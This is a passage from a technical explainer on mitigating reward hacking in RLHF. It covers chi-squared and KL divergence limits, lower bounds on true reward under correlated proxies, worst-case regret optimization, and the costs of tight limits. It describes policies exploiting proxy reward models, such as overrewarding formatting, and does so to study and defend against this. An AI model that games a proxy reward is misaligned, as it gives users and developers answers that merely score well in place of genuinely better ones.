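A limit on chi-squared divergence also prevents catastrophic Goodhart if the scores have finite variance, as in the heavy-tailed example. The average of any such score can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues use this fact to prove a guarantee. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r on the reference policy's answers. With both rewards in standard deviations, any new policy satisfies

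true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The square root is the largest amount by which errors could have inflated the proxy gain. To estimate r, developers need quality labels only for the reference policy's answers. If the right-hand side is positive, true reward must have risen, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement otherwise.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on language models, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Without any limit, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. At the best penalty strengths, it rose to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. That difference is smaller than the spread across the five KL runs (0.27), so the test mainly shows that some limit was essential. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best strengths, which developers can't do in practice. Even the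 true reward was imperfect, because policies could exploit it under enough optimization.

The choice of distance matters more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that changed each dose only slightly still drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range because the changes added up. A KL penalty on individual actions gave a reward of −73,400, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the combinations of situations and actions the policy reached gave −47,600. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, but not for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

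### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same assumption but optimize the policy for the worst true reward that is consistent with it. Any such reward consists of r times the proxy plus a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy on the reference policy's answers. In the worst case, this second part is lowest on exactly the answers that the new policy favors. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the policy therefore maximizes

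r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This is also a lower bound on the true gain, and it is tighter than the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. But both bounds reach zero at the same point, where g² = (1 − r²) · χ², so they guarantee an improvement in the same cases.

Best-of-n illustrates the limits of these guarantees. The two matched proxies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward. The table gives gains in standard deviations, assuming the same correlation within each prompt and normally distributed proxy scores.

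| n | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed true gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | None | None |

The guarantee holds only up to n = 12. A policy can still improve beyond that, and if the errors were pure noise, best-of-16 would gain about 1.25 standard deviations of true quality. But a developer relying on the guarantee would have to stop at a distance of about 1.6 nats. The reinforcement learning runs with these proxies ended at more than 100 nats.

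Liu and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, including one in which a 70-million-parameter reward model was the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. Their policies had higher worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their true rewards were competitive. The method therefore seems to have added robustness with little loss of ordinary performance. However, it optimizes worst-case reward, so it should do well on that measure. An ensemble of reward models improved true reward only slightly in the language model task.

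The method also needs a value for r. For the language model task, Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.4 because it gave the best worst-case reward. If r is too high, the guarantee doesn't hold, and if it is too low, the policy is overly cautious.

### Limiting regret

Worst-case methods can be so cautious that they give up most of the possible improvement. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore minimize the worst-case regret instead, which is how much reward the policy loses compared with the best policy for the same true reward. For each prompt, the true scores may differ from the proxy's by a total of at most δ:

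minimize over policies: the maximum, over all allowed score changes, of (best policy's reward − this policy's reward)

Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ = 1. A policy that maximizes its worst-case reward gives the top two answers 50% probability each, because favoring either would expose it more to an error in that answer's score. A policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives them 75% and 25%, which still hedges but uses more of the proxy's information about which answer is better.

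During training, the method adds a bonus for high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives. This takes little more computation than ordinary GRPO. The method has no KL penalty, but δ grows with KL divergence, on the assumption that the proxy is less reliable farther from the reference policy.

The experiments used a policy with half a billion parameters and a proxy that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's largest improvement in gold reward, averaged over five seeds.

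| Method | Peak gold improvement | KL divergence at the peak, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Ensemble, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| BSPO, a penalty on unfamiliar answers | 0.96 | 42 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 45 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

Optimizing worst-case reward achieved less than two-thirds of plain GRPO's improvement, while the regret method did better than GRPO. This result depends on the version, since a simpler form of the regret method reached only 1.17. Wang and colleagues also used the gold reward model to tune the settings. Peak gold reward can overstate how well unprotected methods would do in practice, because developers may not know when to stop. All the methods could get worse if the policy moved too far, so the regret method still needs a limit.

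It is also unclear how much the method would help when an invariance fails, because the bonus goes to rarely used answers with high scores, whether they are good or merely overrated. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing regret is at least as good as maximizing worst-case reward when the proxy ranks all answers correctly. A reward model that prefers a bulleted answer to a better plain one doesn't meet that condition.

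### What a tight limit costs

A limit on the policy restricts good answers as much as bad ones. The chi-squared penalty that lets an overrated answer's probability rise only from 1 in a million to 11 in a million does the same to an excellent answer with the same score and starting probability. If the reference policy seldom solves a hard problem, a tight limit keeps the policy from learning to solve it reliably.

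The best setting therefore depends on how good the reward model is. Coste and colleagues, for example, could use a much weaker KL penalty with an ensemble than with a single reward model. More preference data also justifies a looser limit, though Aouad and colleagues find that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Developers could set the limit by measuring where an invariance begins to fail. They could save the policy at several distances from the reference policy, rescore its answers with the formatting removed, and stop where removing it begins to change the average score. This method tests only the features that developers know how to remove, and it works only if the invariance fails gradually enough for them to detect the failure at a checkpoint. In the run with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy, such checkpoints could have shown when the proxy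 began to overreward formatting.
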